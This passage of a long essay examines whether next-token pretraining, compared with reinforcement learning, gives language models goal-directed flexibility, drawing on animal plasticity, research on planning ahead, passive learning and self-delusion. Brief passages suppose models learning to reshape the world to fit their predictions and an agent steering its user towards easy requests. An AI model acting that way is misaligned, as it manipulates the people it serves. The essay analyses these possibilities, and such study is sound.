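The two methods can also produce different models when the same context has several continuations. Suppose "skated" follows 60% of the time and "swam" 40%. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Sampling with those probabilities would match the corpus 52% of the time, while always choosing "skated" would match it 60%, so the simple reward favours the second strategy. The discrepancy disappears if the reward for a correct guess is 1/p instead of 1, where p is the probability the model gave that guess, and the training program treats this reward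 as a constant when it computes the gradient. The average update is then exactly ∇log p. Patel is therefore right that next-token prediction can be written as reinforcement learning, though with an unusual reward.

But the corpus would still fix the next state even if we made the episodes longer. We could treat a passage of 1,000 tokens as a single episode and add up all the rewards, but with teacher forcing no sampled guess could affect a later reward, so the average update would be the same as for 1,000 separate episodes. Pretraining therefore differs from the program-repair task in that its predictions don't affect later inputs, and its short horizon follows from this.

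In his essay, Patel grants that developers don't specifically train language models to model how their actions will affect the world. His main concern is whether pretraining gives later reinforcement learning a useful start. His reply counters the claim that prediction and reinforcement learning have nothing in common, but doesn't answer Sutton's point about influence.

Whether a predictor must influence what it predicts to have a goal depends partly on what we mean by "goal". A weather forecaster has no influence on tomorrow's rain, but most people would say her goal is to forecast it correctly. Unlike a model in pretraining, though, she can choose where to put her instruments. The environmental complexity thesis doesn't depend on whether goals require influence, because it concerns whether responding to cues is an advantage, and the standard models of plasticity also leave out such influence.

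Sutton discussed language models again in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Javed is his former student, and the two have founded a company to build agents that keep learning. In the interview, Sutton neither repeats nor withdraws the point about influence. His main complaint is that a language model's weights never change while people are using it. He had made this complaint in 2025, but he gives it more emphasis here. He also calls language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and estimates that the capable use of language is about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, provided that learning continues afterwards.

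Frozen weights and lack of influence are separate problems. A model that kept updating its weights on a live news feed would keep learning without influencing the news, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would have influenced its training data but would learn nothing more in its weights. Solving the problem Sutton stressed in 2026 would therefore not solve the one he raised in 2025.

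### What an animal can do that a predictor cannot

An animal can sometimes gather more information before it makes a decision. The duck that relied on a cold October lost an average of 0.58 units of fitness per winter because the cue sometimes misled it. If it could check the lake for ice in December and still have time to fly south, it would avoid those losses, and the visit would be worthwhile as long as it reduced fitness by less than 0.58 units. A model in pretraining that can't tell from the story whether the lake is frozen can't ask the writer or look up another passage. A transformer gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others, but it can only choose among tokens that the corpus has already supplied. In reinforcement learning, a model can get credit for opening a file when reading it makes a repair possible.

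The biological case for flexible behaviour doesn't depend on this ability. The duck benefits from the October cue even if it can never inspect the lake. But an animal that can improve a poor cue, as in Godfrey-Smith's signal detection model, benefits from flexibility in more situations. A predictor without this ability can use only the cues the text contains.

Next-token prediction also gives a model no practice in recovering from its own errors. The model repairing a program had to deal with the failure its bad edit had caused, but with teacher forcing, a wrong prediction leaves nothing to repair. A corpus contains many examples of people correcting their mistakes, but those aren't the mistakes this model would make.

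The simple models of plasticity don't require this kind of recovery, because each decision in them is independent of the others. But an animal needs it to carry out a long sequence of actions successfully. When building a nest, for example, it has to notice if the last twig has slipped and fix the problem.

Animals can also make their surroundings easier to deal with. A burrow stays at a fairly even temperature, so an animal that digs one needs to respond less to the weather. The second part of the gradient above describes a similar possibility for a predictor. Suppose half of a model's text is bus timetables, with a loss of 0.1 bits per token, and half is novels, with a loss of 3 bits, so the average loss is 1.55 bits. If the model's outputs could raise the share of timetables to 90%, the average would fall to 0.39 bits, even though the model would be no better at predicting either kind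 of text.

Because its predictions don't affect later inputs, a model in pretraining can't reduce its loss by avoiding the novels. It can only predict them better. In this respect, fixed text puts more pressure on a model to handle varied conditions than an environment it could simplify would. The biological case for flexibility doesn't require that an animal be able to simplify its environment, and an animal that does so may need less flexibility. However, the ability to change one's circumstances is central to Dewey's account of how organisms solve problems.

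Finally, nothing in a fixed corpus adapts to the model. The philosopher Kim Sterelny describes animals as living in hostile environments, where other organisms hide information or give misleading signals because they gain from the animal's mistakes. Suppose 90 out of 100 striped insects sting, and birds avoid anything with stripes. The ten harmless insects gain protection from looking like the others. If they multiply until there are 90 of them, only half of the striped insects sting. The birds' use of the cue has made it unreliable. A bird might now do better by also checking wing shape, until the harmless insects evolve to match that as well.

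Text contains a great deal of deception. A model predicting a fraudulent letter may well benefit from noticing signs of fraud, and a murder mystery misleads its readers on purpose. But the writers were trying to deceive human readers. If the model misses the signs in one fraudulent letter, nobody rewrites the next letter in the corpus to exploit the weakness. The corpus can be difficult, but it doesn't become more difficult because the model has improved. (Text that people write later may respond to earlier models, which is a slower and less direct kind of feedback.)

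Sutton gave a related reason in 2026 for thinking that no fixed set of data could be enough. He holds that the world is always vastly more complex than any agent in it, which he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. He argued in an interview with Sequoia Capital that this must be true because the world contains many other agents, and no simulation could tell him what the people he is talking to are thinking. This argument applies more to animals with clever rivals than to the duck.

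The simplest argument for flexibility is that responding to a cue can beat doing the same thing every time, and this argument requires none of these kinds of feedback. Arguments based on hostile environments do require opponents who adapt. Such opponents can explain why selection might keep favouring better ways of using cues long after the first ones evolved. In a fixed corpus, the best attainable loss does not change, so training can improve a model only a little more once it comes close to that loss.

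Agency may require more than flexibility. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) assess language models by the standards of embodied theories of mind, which tie the mind closely to a living body and its activity. They argue that an autonomous agent must be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interaction with its environment. They judge that a language model fails the first two tests, partly fails the third, and isn't even directly affected by what it does. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" and think it can take part in purposeful tasks without having purposes of its own.

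If they are right, a model could respond very flexibly to text and still lack agency. Feedback alone wouldn't satisfy them either, because even in reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect what it observes, the developers choose which outcomes earn a reward. Their conclusion is compatible with the claim that text favours cue use, because the duck benefits from using its October cue wherever its goals come from.

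### Computation that serves later predictions

Although a model's outputs don't affect its later inputs in pretraining, its internal calculations at one position can affect its predictions at later positions. At every position, a transformer computes lists of numbers called hidden states, which its attention layers can use at later positions. Training can therefore favour a calculation that is useless for predicting the next token but helps predict a token twenty places later.

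Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show where this appears in the gradient. Imagine that the model has a separate copy of its weights, θᵢ, at each position i, and let ℓⱼ be the expected loss at position j. The gradient for the shared weights is the sum of all these terms:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ

The terms with j greater than i adjust the calculation at an earlier position to improve a later prediction. Like the policy gradient, they give credit for something that happens later, but the credit passes through hidden states, and the model can prepare for a later token without changing it.

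Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why hidden states might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant now. In breadcrumbs, whatever is most useful for predicting the next token also happens to be useful later. To separate the two, they trained some models "myopically", blocking gradients from later losses to earlier computations. A myopic model can still use earlier hidden states, but training does not adjust those states to improve later predictions.

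The first task rewards preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number and a switch. If the switch is off, the answer is the number itself. If it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10x), a rapidly oscillating function, over the previous ten numbers. A small two-layer transformer would struggle to calculate ten such values at once, but it can calculate one at each position and add them up when it needs them. The ordinary models did this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which gives any value a 90% chance of never being needed. In that setting, the ordinary model's loss, adjusted for how rarely the switch was on, was 0.096. The myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always answers zero.

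Preparation mattered much less on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on web passages cut to 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A version that couldn't use any earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Most of what the hidden states carried forward seems to have been breadcrumbs. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but those models had already had ordinary pretraining, so the comparison measures the effect of changing the method partway through training.

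*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger gap on simple children's stories. Its tiny models reached an average loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The texts and models differ too much for a direct comparison with GPT-2, but model size clearly isn't the only thing that determines how much preparation helps. Grammatical information was about as easy to read from the myopic models' hidden states as from those of the ordinary models. Information about how far into the story a passage came depended more on later predictions.

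Rofin and colleagues identify a third way a model can come to hold information it doesn't need immediately. Because the model uses the same weights at every position, a calculation that training favours at one position also happens at others, including those where it has no use. They tested this on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. On any turn, the contents of some squares don't affect which moves are legal. The model represented those squares less accurately than the ones that mattered, but better than chance. The training signal for them came from later predictions and from the shared weights. Next-token prediction can therefore lead a model to keep track of conditions before they affect its output.

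Rofin and colleagues' evidence from a larger model fits breadcrumbs better than pre-caching. They switched off individual features (directions in the hidden states that tend to correspond to a recognisable property) in the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma 2 and measured how much the predictions changed. Some features mostly affected the next token and others mostly affected later ones. If models looked ahead by pre-caching, the features with the strongest effects on later tokens should have been the most useful for guessing those tokens in advance, but they contributed less to such guesses.

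Rhyming verse gives a clearer case of preparation. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", a word its hidden states already represented before the line began. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model often ended with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. But Anthropic had trained the model further after pretraining, so the result can't show that next-token prediction was enough to produce the planning.

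Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions straight from pretraining and versions trained further to follow instructions. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they recorded the hidden states at the end of many first lines and calculated the average difference between lines with one rhyme and lines with the other. They then added this difference, slightly enlarged, at a single token near the end of a new first line and let the model write the second. In one model, the change towards "-ight" turned the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

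They also checked whether the words in the middle of the line set up the rhyme. They gave the model only the second line, without its last word, and asked it to complete the line again. Without the first line, the model had no direct information about the rhyme, yet all the models produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The versions with instruction training rhymed better, but those without it also showed the effect. Pretraining therefore seems to be enough for a modest form of planning, though later training may strengthen it.

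This is less surprising if we count a writer's plan among a text's hidden conditions. A poet who has chosen "rabbit" for the end of a line picks the earlier words to lead up to it, so a model that guesses the rhyme before the line begins can predict those words better. Because the guess helps from the next token onward, rhyme planning could arise without any pressure to sacrifice accuracy on the current token for accuracy on later ones. When the model generates text, its guess about how a writer would finish the line can serve as a plan for finishing it.

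### The active-inference reading

According to active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an organism tries to reduce the difference between what it predicts and what it senses, either by revising its prediction or by acting to change the world. Someone who expects to feel warm but feels cold can accept that the room is cold or light a fire.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, apply the theory to language models. They treat pretraining as perception. They compare a model's training data to overheard conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year, which would force a listener to keep many hypotheses open about what was happening. They count a model's outputs as actions because people publish them, follow advice in them and feed them into other software. The model can therefore affect the world, including the texts that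 later models learn from, but it mostly lacks a way to perceive the effects of its actions.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore see the passivity of language models as a matter of degree. In 2023, they expected developers to close the gap in three ways, each with faster feedback than the last. Text from one model could enter the training data of the next, developers could train a model on its conversations with users, or a model could update its weights continuously as it interacted. They predicted that tighter feedback would make models more aware of themselves and more like agents. Such models might learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody intended it.

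A closed loop isn't enough for this last prediction to hold. Suppose a model's outputs fill the web with bus timetables and its successor trains on the result. The successor's loss may be lower, but ordinary pretraining treats the corpus as fixed. It uses only the first part of the two-part gradient, so it doesn't reinforce the outputs that made the corpus easier to predict. A drive to simplify the data would develop only if something else rewarded those outputs. Developers might reward them unintentionally by keeping the models with the lowest loss on text that those models had influenced, or a training method might include the second part of the gradient. Kulveit and colleagues also require successive models to be similar enough to treat one another's actions as their own, and feedback through published text alone doesn't guarantee that.

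## What can be learned about acting from records of others' actions

A corpus contains many records of what people did and what happened next. Programmers describe how they tracked down a fault, cooks explain why a first batch burned, and chess players comment on games they lost. A model in pretraining can't affect any of these events, but it might still learn how to act from the records. Experiments with animals and with neural networks have produced conflicting results about how far someone else's experience can replace one's own.

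### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on kittens reared in the dark. For three hours a day, they put the kittens in pairs into a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and a mechanism carried the other along, so that both saw much the same scenes. The carried kitten could move its legs but not walk anywhere. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a small drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, while the carried ones showed no sign that they could. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight.

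In 1970, Hein and colleagues had each kitten use one eye while walking and the other while riding in the carousel. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used for walking and failed it with the other. A general reluctance to react to what they saw, which riding might have caused, would have affected both eyes.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the original result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues suggested that the carried kittens had failed because they paid less attention. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others start a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one without walking. Kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them did not. But the kittens watching the cars could move their heads freely, so the experiment doesn't show that a completely passive animal can learn to see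 depth. Held's team had also reported that people wearing prisms learned to correct for the shifted view only when they moved their own hands. Several other laboratories found no such difference, and by the late 1970s the prevailing view was that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

The carried kitten is also an imperfect model of a reader. It saw the scenes that the other kitten's walking produced, but it had no access to the signals the other kitten sent to its legs, and its own leg movements were unrelated to what it saw. A corpus, by contrast, often includes both people's actions and the results.

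### A network trained on another network's games

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) based their study on the kitten experiment but gave the passive learner the actions and rewards as well as the scenes. They trained pairs of networks on Atari video games. Each network estimates how much reward will follow each possible action in a given situation. The active network plays by choosing the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. The passive network has the same design but different initial weights, and trains on the same data in the same order. It plays only when the researchers measure its performance.

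The passive network did much worse than the active one in all but the easiest games, and Ostrovski and colleagues found the same general pattern across 57 games. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active network usually took, but agreed less on the values of other actions. After 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of the situations the active network encountered, averaged over the games.

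An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. At some point in a game, going left is worth 10 points and going right is worth 4, and the active network goes left 99 times out of 100. The data keep the passive network's estimate for "left" close to 10. Its estimate for "right" depends on very few examples, so it can drift to 11 as the weights change to fit other situations. When the passive network plays, it goes right and gets 4. If it were training on its own games, it would go right nearly every time, and the low scores would soon bring the estimate down. But its training data come from the active network, which rarely goes right.

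Ostrovski and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. The networks learn partly from their own estimates of later rewards, so an error in one estimate can spread to others. But when the passive network used the active network's estimates instead, so that both learned from identical targets, the gap shrank only a little. This change stopped the passive network from overestimating rewards relative to the active one, so overestimation couldn't be the basic cause.

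The coverage of the data mattered more. The passive network came closer to the active one's score when the active network made more random moves, because the data then included more actions that the active network would otherwise have avoided. Random changes in how the game responded didn't have this benefit. A larger store of past games also helped, though it mostly delayed the passive network's decline. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive network's training data came from its own games, and it disappeared at 50%.

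Gaps in the data are harmful because a network extrapolates from actions it has seen often to those it has seen rarely. In one test, the passive network trained only its last layer and shared the rest with the active network. It then played as well as the active network, apparently because training less of the network left less room for bad extrapolation.

A network that plays well can get worse when it trains only on records of another player's actions. Ostrovski and colleagues made an exact copy of a trained network, stopped training the original and let it keep playing. The copy then trained on records of the original's play and quickly got worse at all but the easiest games. The same happened when the copy only had to predict the total reward that had followed each recorded action, which is ordinary prediction of fixed data, as in pretraining. The copy's predictions were accurate for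 the actions in the data, but it made large errors on rare actions, and some of these errors led it to choose the wrong move.

From this, Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that learning to act with such networks is unstable on almost any fixed set of data. The conjecture seems too broad to settle the matter for language models, because a model in pretraining learns how probable each recorded action is instead of picking the action with the highest estimated reward. In the example, it would give "right" a probability of about 1%, and the many examples of "left" would keep that probability low because the two must add up to 1. A model that imitates a good player can therefore avoid "right" without estimating its reward. The problem could return if someone used the model to predict the results of several actions and then chose the action with the best predicted result, since the corpus might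 contain few examples of some of them.

### Learning to experiment from an expert's records

Copying an expert's action helps only if the same action suits the new situation. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a learner could instead learn a method for finding out what to do. Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, some of which affect others. The pattern of effects, called a causal graph, changes every episode. Each variable that is affected by others equals a weighted sum of their values plus noise, and negative results are reduced to a fifth of their size.

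The agent first has five steps to experiment. At each step, it sets one variable to 4 or −4 and sees how the others change. It then receives a target variable, which it has to make as large as possible. The training records came from an expert that set each variable once, worked out the graph from the results and took the best action. The agent was a transformer that learned to give the expert's actions a high probability, which is next-token prediction applied to actions.

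In the training graphs, D never affected E, either directly or through another variable, though the two could be correlated through a common cause. At test, D was the main influence on E, and the agent had to maximise E. Each variable had its own input and actions, so what the agent had learned about A's effect on E would not automatically carry over to D. The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward.

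Simple rules can also do fairly well in this environment, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent with several of them. Suppose D affects B with a weight of 1.5, B affects E with a weight of 2, and negative results shrink to a fifth of their size, ignoring noise. While experimenting, the agent sets D to −4, which moves B to −1.2 and E to −0.48, and sets B to 4, which raises E to 8. An agent that repeated whichever experiment gave the highest E would set B to 4 again and get 8. So would one that looked for the largest change in E. But setting D to 4 would raise B to 6 and E to 12. The agent never tried this, so it has to work it out by combining the results of the two experiments. The trained agent matched the expert's choices significantly more often than either rule, and more often than two other rules based on correlations.

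The agent also learned which experiments to run. In a larger version with ten variables, only five mattered in any episode, and a cue in the input marked which ones. Lampinen and colleagues kept some of the 252 possible sets of five out of the training records. Given a new set, the agent quickly learned to test each relevant variable once and leave the others alone. In the terms used for biology, this is a flexible response to a cue rather than a fixed routine.

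The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data can learn associations but can't reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen and colleagues reply, in part, that a record of an experiment contains its results even if the reader took no part in it. A student who reads that setting D to 4 raised E has better evidence about causes than one who reads only that D and E tend to be high together.

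This reply holds only if the data contain experts' interventions and their results, and the learner can intervene at test time. The learner can get a method for investigating graphs from the records, but not the structure of a graph it hasn't yet met. In a follow-up experiment, agents that could only observe at test time failed the task. Even when both conditions hold, success isn't certain. In earlier work by Kosoy and colleagues on a related causal task, an agent that copied recorded actions did poorly, and a more sophisticated one did somewhat better only when the researchers forced it to explore.

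Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations made such learning easier. In another of their environments, the agent sees objects that differ in colour, shape and texture, and earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one particular feature. It can first use a magic wand to change objects and find out which feature matters. Agents learned the task more readily when they also had to predict short explanations, such as that an object was correct because of its unique shape.

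Explanations could even determine which feature agents used when the rewards did not. In one set of records, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. When agents learned to predict explanations about one feature, either shape or texture, they later chose objects by that feature. This is encouraging for learning from text, where people often explain why something worked.

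Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four complete games. Each included tests of all three features, but only two of the features were ever the right answer. The model then had to play a game in which the third was right. At each step, it chose the option it gave the highest probability. It succeeded when both the examples and its own play included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Without them, it had some success when the right feature was one of the two from the examples, but it did not generalise to the third.

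This is good evidence that text prediction alone can produce a model that extends a method of experimenting to a new case. But the four games demonstrated the method, so Chinchilla didn't have to come up with it. Lampinen and colleagues also selected examples that worked well for the two familiar features, and they assumed in the test that the model would pick the object it had just changed. These choices made the task easier than finding a fault in an unfamiliar program, where nobody supplies a short list of possible experiments.

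### Mistaking one's own choice for an expert's

Records can mislead a learner when the people in them knew something that the records leave out, because observing an event is different from bringing it about. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a farmer who uses a sprinkler more in some seasons than in others. Suppose that the dry and wet seasons are equally long. In the dry season, the sprinkler runs on 80% of days and it rains on 10%. In the wet season, the sprinkler runs on 10% of days and it rains on 60%. Rain then falls on 35% of all days. If a passer-by sees the sprinkler running, it is probably the dry season, and the chance of rain is only about 16%. If the farmer instead runs it on a day picked at random, the chance of rain is still 35%, because switching on a sprinkler doesn't change the season. Statisticians write the passer-by's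 probability as P(rain | on) and the farmer's as P(rain | do(on)).

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model that learns by prediction can confuse the two. In the example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

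As a prediction of the expert, the model is perfectly sound. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now suppose that the model chooses instead of the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as the expert's, the same calculation gives probability 1 that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, the calculation would have given probability 1 for box 2. The correct probability is still one half, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

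They compare two ways of updating beliefs after an action a and an observation o. The symbol θ stands for the hidden fact, such as the position of the prize, and ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The first formula is correct for an expert's action, which is evidence about what the expert knew. The second, which omits P(a | θ), is correct for the model's own action, because the model can learn from what happens after it acts but not from the fact that it chose the action.

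Opening the box would reveal the truth, but the error can persist when outcomes are uncertain. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the model gives arm 3 a 20% chance of being the best, then pulls it and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as its own action, the chance falls to 8%, as it should. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the chance rises to 33%, because the evidence from an expert choosing arm 3 outweighs the bad result. Each further failure then doubles the odds of arm 3 relative to every other arm. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each method. Two of the three runs settled on a bad arm when the model treated its pulls as the expert's, whereas all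 three mostly used the best arm by the end when it treated them as its own.

Something similar could happen when a language model writes a report. Suppose a corpus contains many garage reports by mechanics who inspected the car before they wrote "The fuel pump has failed", but the reports leave out the inspection. A model then writes a report on a car that nobody has inspected. It might write this sentence because 30% of such reports contain it. In the corpus, the sentence is excellent evidence that the pump has failed, so the model would continue as though it had, even though the real chance is still about 30%.

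The error disappears if the model can see what the expert saw, because the expert's choice then adds no information. If a label shows where the prize is, a model that copies the expert will open the right box and correctly expect a prize. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations can often reveal enough of the hidden fact to make the error small. The error also disappears if the expert has no private information. If an action depends only on what is in the record, P(a | θ) is the same for every θ and cancels out, so the two formulas agree.

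This seems to explain why Lampinen and colleagues' agent avoided the problem. Their expert started its experiments at a random variable and then went through the rest in order, so its choice of experiments carried no information about the graph. Its final action depended on the results, which the agent could also see. The agent could therefore learn from the records how to act when it didn't know the answer, whereas the records of the two boxes show only people who already knew it.

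More data of the same kind would not fix self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and then having an expert who knows the hidden fact reveal the right action. A fixed corpus can't provide this, because once the model opens a different box from the one in the record, the rest of that record no longer applies. Switching to a record in which the expert opened the box the model chose doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place in that record. Asking for a successful outcome doesn't help either. Half of the records that end with a prize begin with box 1 and half with box 2, so the model would still have to guess.

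More varied records might help. Suppose 10% of the records come from novices who open a box at random. If nothing in the text distinguishes them from the experts, 95% of all the records end with a prize, and the model will predict a prize with 95% probability after any choice. But if the text shows that the person was guessing, the best prediction is a 50% chance of a prize. A model that has learned this distinction could avoid the delusion when its context indicates that it is guessing too. Who is acting and what they know are then hidden conditions of the text, like the state of the lake in a story.

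### What the records cover and what the learner can try

What can be learned also depends on the form of the recorded actions. A description of how to ride a bicycle leaves out most of what the rider's muscles do, so its reader is in a position similar to the carried kitten's. A record of a programming session, however, can contain the exact commands the programmer typed, and a language model can produce the same commands. Passive learning should therefore work better for tasks that people do in writing than for those that depend on bodily skill.

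The records also need to include poor choices and their results. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive network had too few examples of actions that a good player avoids. A corpus has many authors of very different ability, which may give it wider coverage than the games of one skilled player. But people often publish only what worked. A finished program doesn't contain the edits its author tried and abandoned, while a forum discussion of a bug in that program may describe several of them. A model can therefore learn more from the discussion about what to do when a repair fails, even if the finished program is better code.

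How useful this knowledge is depends on what the model can do at test time. Suppose the novices in the records open a box at random and, if they find a frog, open the other box. A model that has learned to do the same gets the prize half the time if it may open only one box, and every time if it may open two. The experts' records contain no examples of someone finding a frog, so a model trained only on them has little guidance about what to do after finding one.

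The learner must also be able to use what it finds. The passive network could act during testing, but its estimates were stored in weights that no longer changed, so a bad result didn't correct them. The agent that learned to experiment kept the results in its context and adapted to them through in-context learning. Ostrovski and colleagues found the same gap with R2D2, a game-playing agent with a memory, so memory alone isn't enough. The training records must also include examples of people trying something, seeing the result and changing course.

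Lampinen and colleagues' experiments support this only for small causal systems without loops, and the language model they tested, Chinchilla, dates from 2022. Newer models are far more capable, but developers usually train them on tasks before release, so when one repairs a program by trial and error, its success alone doesn't show how much of the method it learned from text. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with active training to develop more reliable strategies than those trained only passively.

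## What changes in reinforcement learning on tasks

In reinforcement learning on tasks, a language model's outputs affect what it reads next, but how much depends on the task. A model answering an exam question reads only its own words before it gets a score, while a model repairing a program reads files and error messages it might not have seen if it had acted differently.

### Three degrees of interaction

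The simplest kind of task has an answer that a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for mathematics and code. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Unlike in teacher forcing, each token the model writes becomes part of its next context. If it writes "7 × 8 = 54" in one line, it has to write the next line with that mistake in its context. Nothing else responds to what the model writes, so until the score arrives, it gets no information that wasn't already in the question or its own weights.

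Reinforcement learning on tasks gives a model practice in recovering from its own mistakes, though some of that ability can come from pretraining. Yue and colleagues show an answer that Qwen2.5-7B gave, before any reinforcement learning, to a puzzle about how many residents of a town own four different things. The model arrived at a negative number of residents, wrote that there must be an error, tried again, reached an impossible equation, and got the right answer on its third approach. This success was hand-picked from 2,048 attempts at very hard questions, so it shows only that such recovery is possible.

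In a multi-step task with tools, the model's actions also reach files, programs or people, and their responses enter its context. The model itself only writes text. A surrounding program, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, runs the model's commands and returns the results. When the episode ends, the training program usually restores everything except the model's weights to its starting state. If the task is to repair broken software, for example, the next attempt begins with the same faults.

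Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a third kind of training, in which nothing is restored. They object that little or no information carries over between a language model's episodes, while an animal lives in one stream of actions and observations that lasts for years. The agents they propose would keep adapting throughout such a stream and could pursue long-term goals. For example, a health assistant connected to someone's wearable devices might suggest a new bedtime in March and observe its effect on the person's sleep in April.

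Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of actions. For example, people who eat a cake would judge the recipe, instead of an expert who only reads it. They argue that an agent trained on experts' advance judgements can't discover anything that the experts underrate. They also suggest that agents should learn to predict the effects of their own actions and plan with those predictions. They report no test of an agent with all these features. Of the three kinds of training, the one they propose is the closest to an animal's life, because an action can change the conditions for every later task, as digging a burrow does.

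### One repair episode

In the earlier repair episode, the model interacted only with files and tests. Now suppose it also interacts with a person. A shop's software applies two 10% discounts to an item priced at 100 and charges 80 instead of 81, because it adds the discounts together instead of applying one after the other. The model finds the mistake in the pricing file and corrects it, but a test for gift vouchers, which use the same code, now fails. The model asks the shop's owner whether vouchers come off before or after the percentage discounts. The owner says after, the model edits the code again, all the tests pass, and the reward is 1.

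The pricing file already existed, so opening it only determined what the model read. The voucher failure and the owner's reply happened only because of what the model had done. The difference is like that between an animal looking behind a rock and knocking the rock over.

The training program still has to assign credit to individual actions. A common method has the model attempt each task several times, then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, and each success gets a value of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. In the basic version of the method, every action in an attempt gets the same value, so the edit that broke the vouchers gets as much credit as the question that led to the repair.

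This may help explain a result in Zhu, Jin and colleagues' *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on multi-step tasks, including programming tasks with tests, then compared the quality of its next actions with those of the original model in identical situations. The trained model acted better in only 46.8% of the programming situations. But when they inserted a mistake just before the comparison, it acted better in 67.3%, and it went on to complete the task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original. Results were similar in a small game about crossing a frozen lake.

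During training on the programming tasks, average reward per episode rose by 0.33 while average action quality fell by 0.10. The trained model's advantage also shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when it could take only a few turns. It had apparently become better at repairing mistakes but not at avoiding them. In the lake game, where Zhu and colleagues could calculate exactly how good each move was, rewarding good moves directly made the model much less dependent on extra turns. This fits the idea that shared credit was part of the problem.

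The gains in recovery are good evidence that interaction puts a pressure on the model that pretraining lacks.

### Feedback can reduce variety

An agent's choices determine its data, so as it settles on one way of acting, it sees less of what the alternatives lead to. In the earlier example, a model learns to open the first of two files because it succeeds more often that way. Once it opens the second file in only 10 of every 1,000 episodes, it would rarely come across the evidence if the fault moved there. In the corpus from the same example, programmers opened the second file 60% of the time, and that figure stays the same whatever the model learns.

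Developers usually choose the tasks, so the agent's habits narrow what it encounters within each task but not the range of tasks. In a continuing stream of interaction, the agent might also narrow the range of tasks, for instance by steering its user towards requests it handles well.

Researchers have measured this narrowing in several ways, including by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it writes. Entropy is lower when the model concentrates probability on fewer tokens. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Yue and colleagues found an entropy of about 0.47 for a pretrained model and 0.22 after reinforcement learning, with the same sampling settings.

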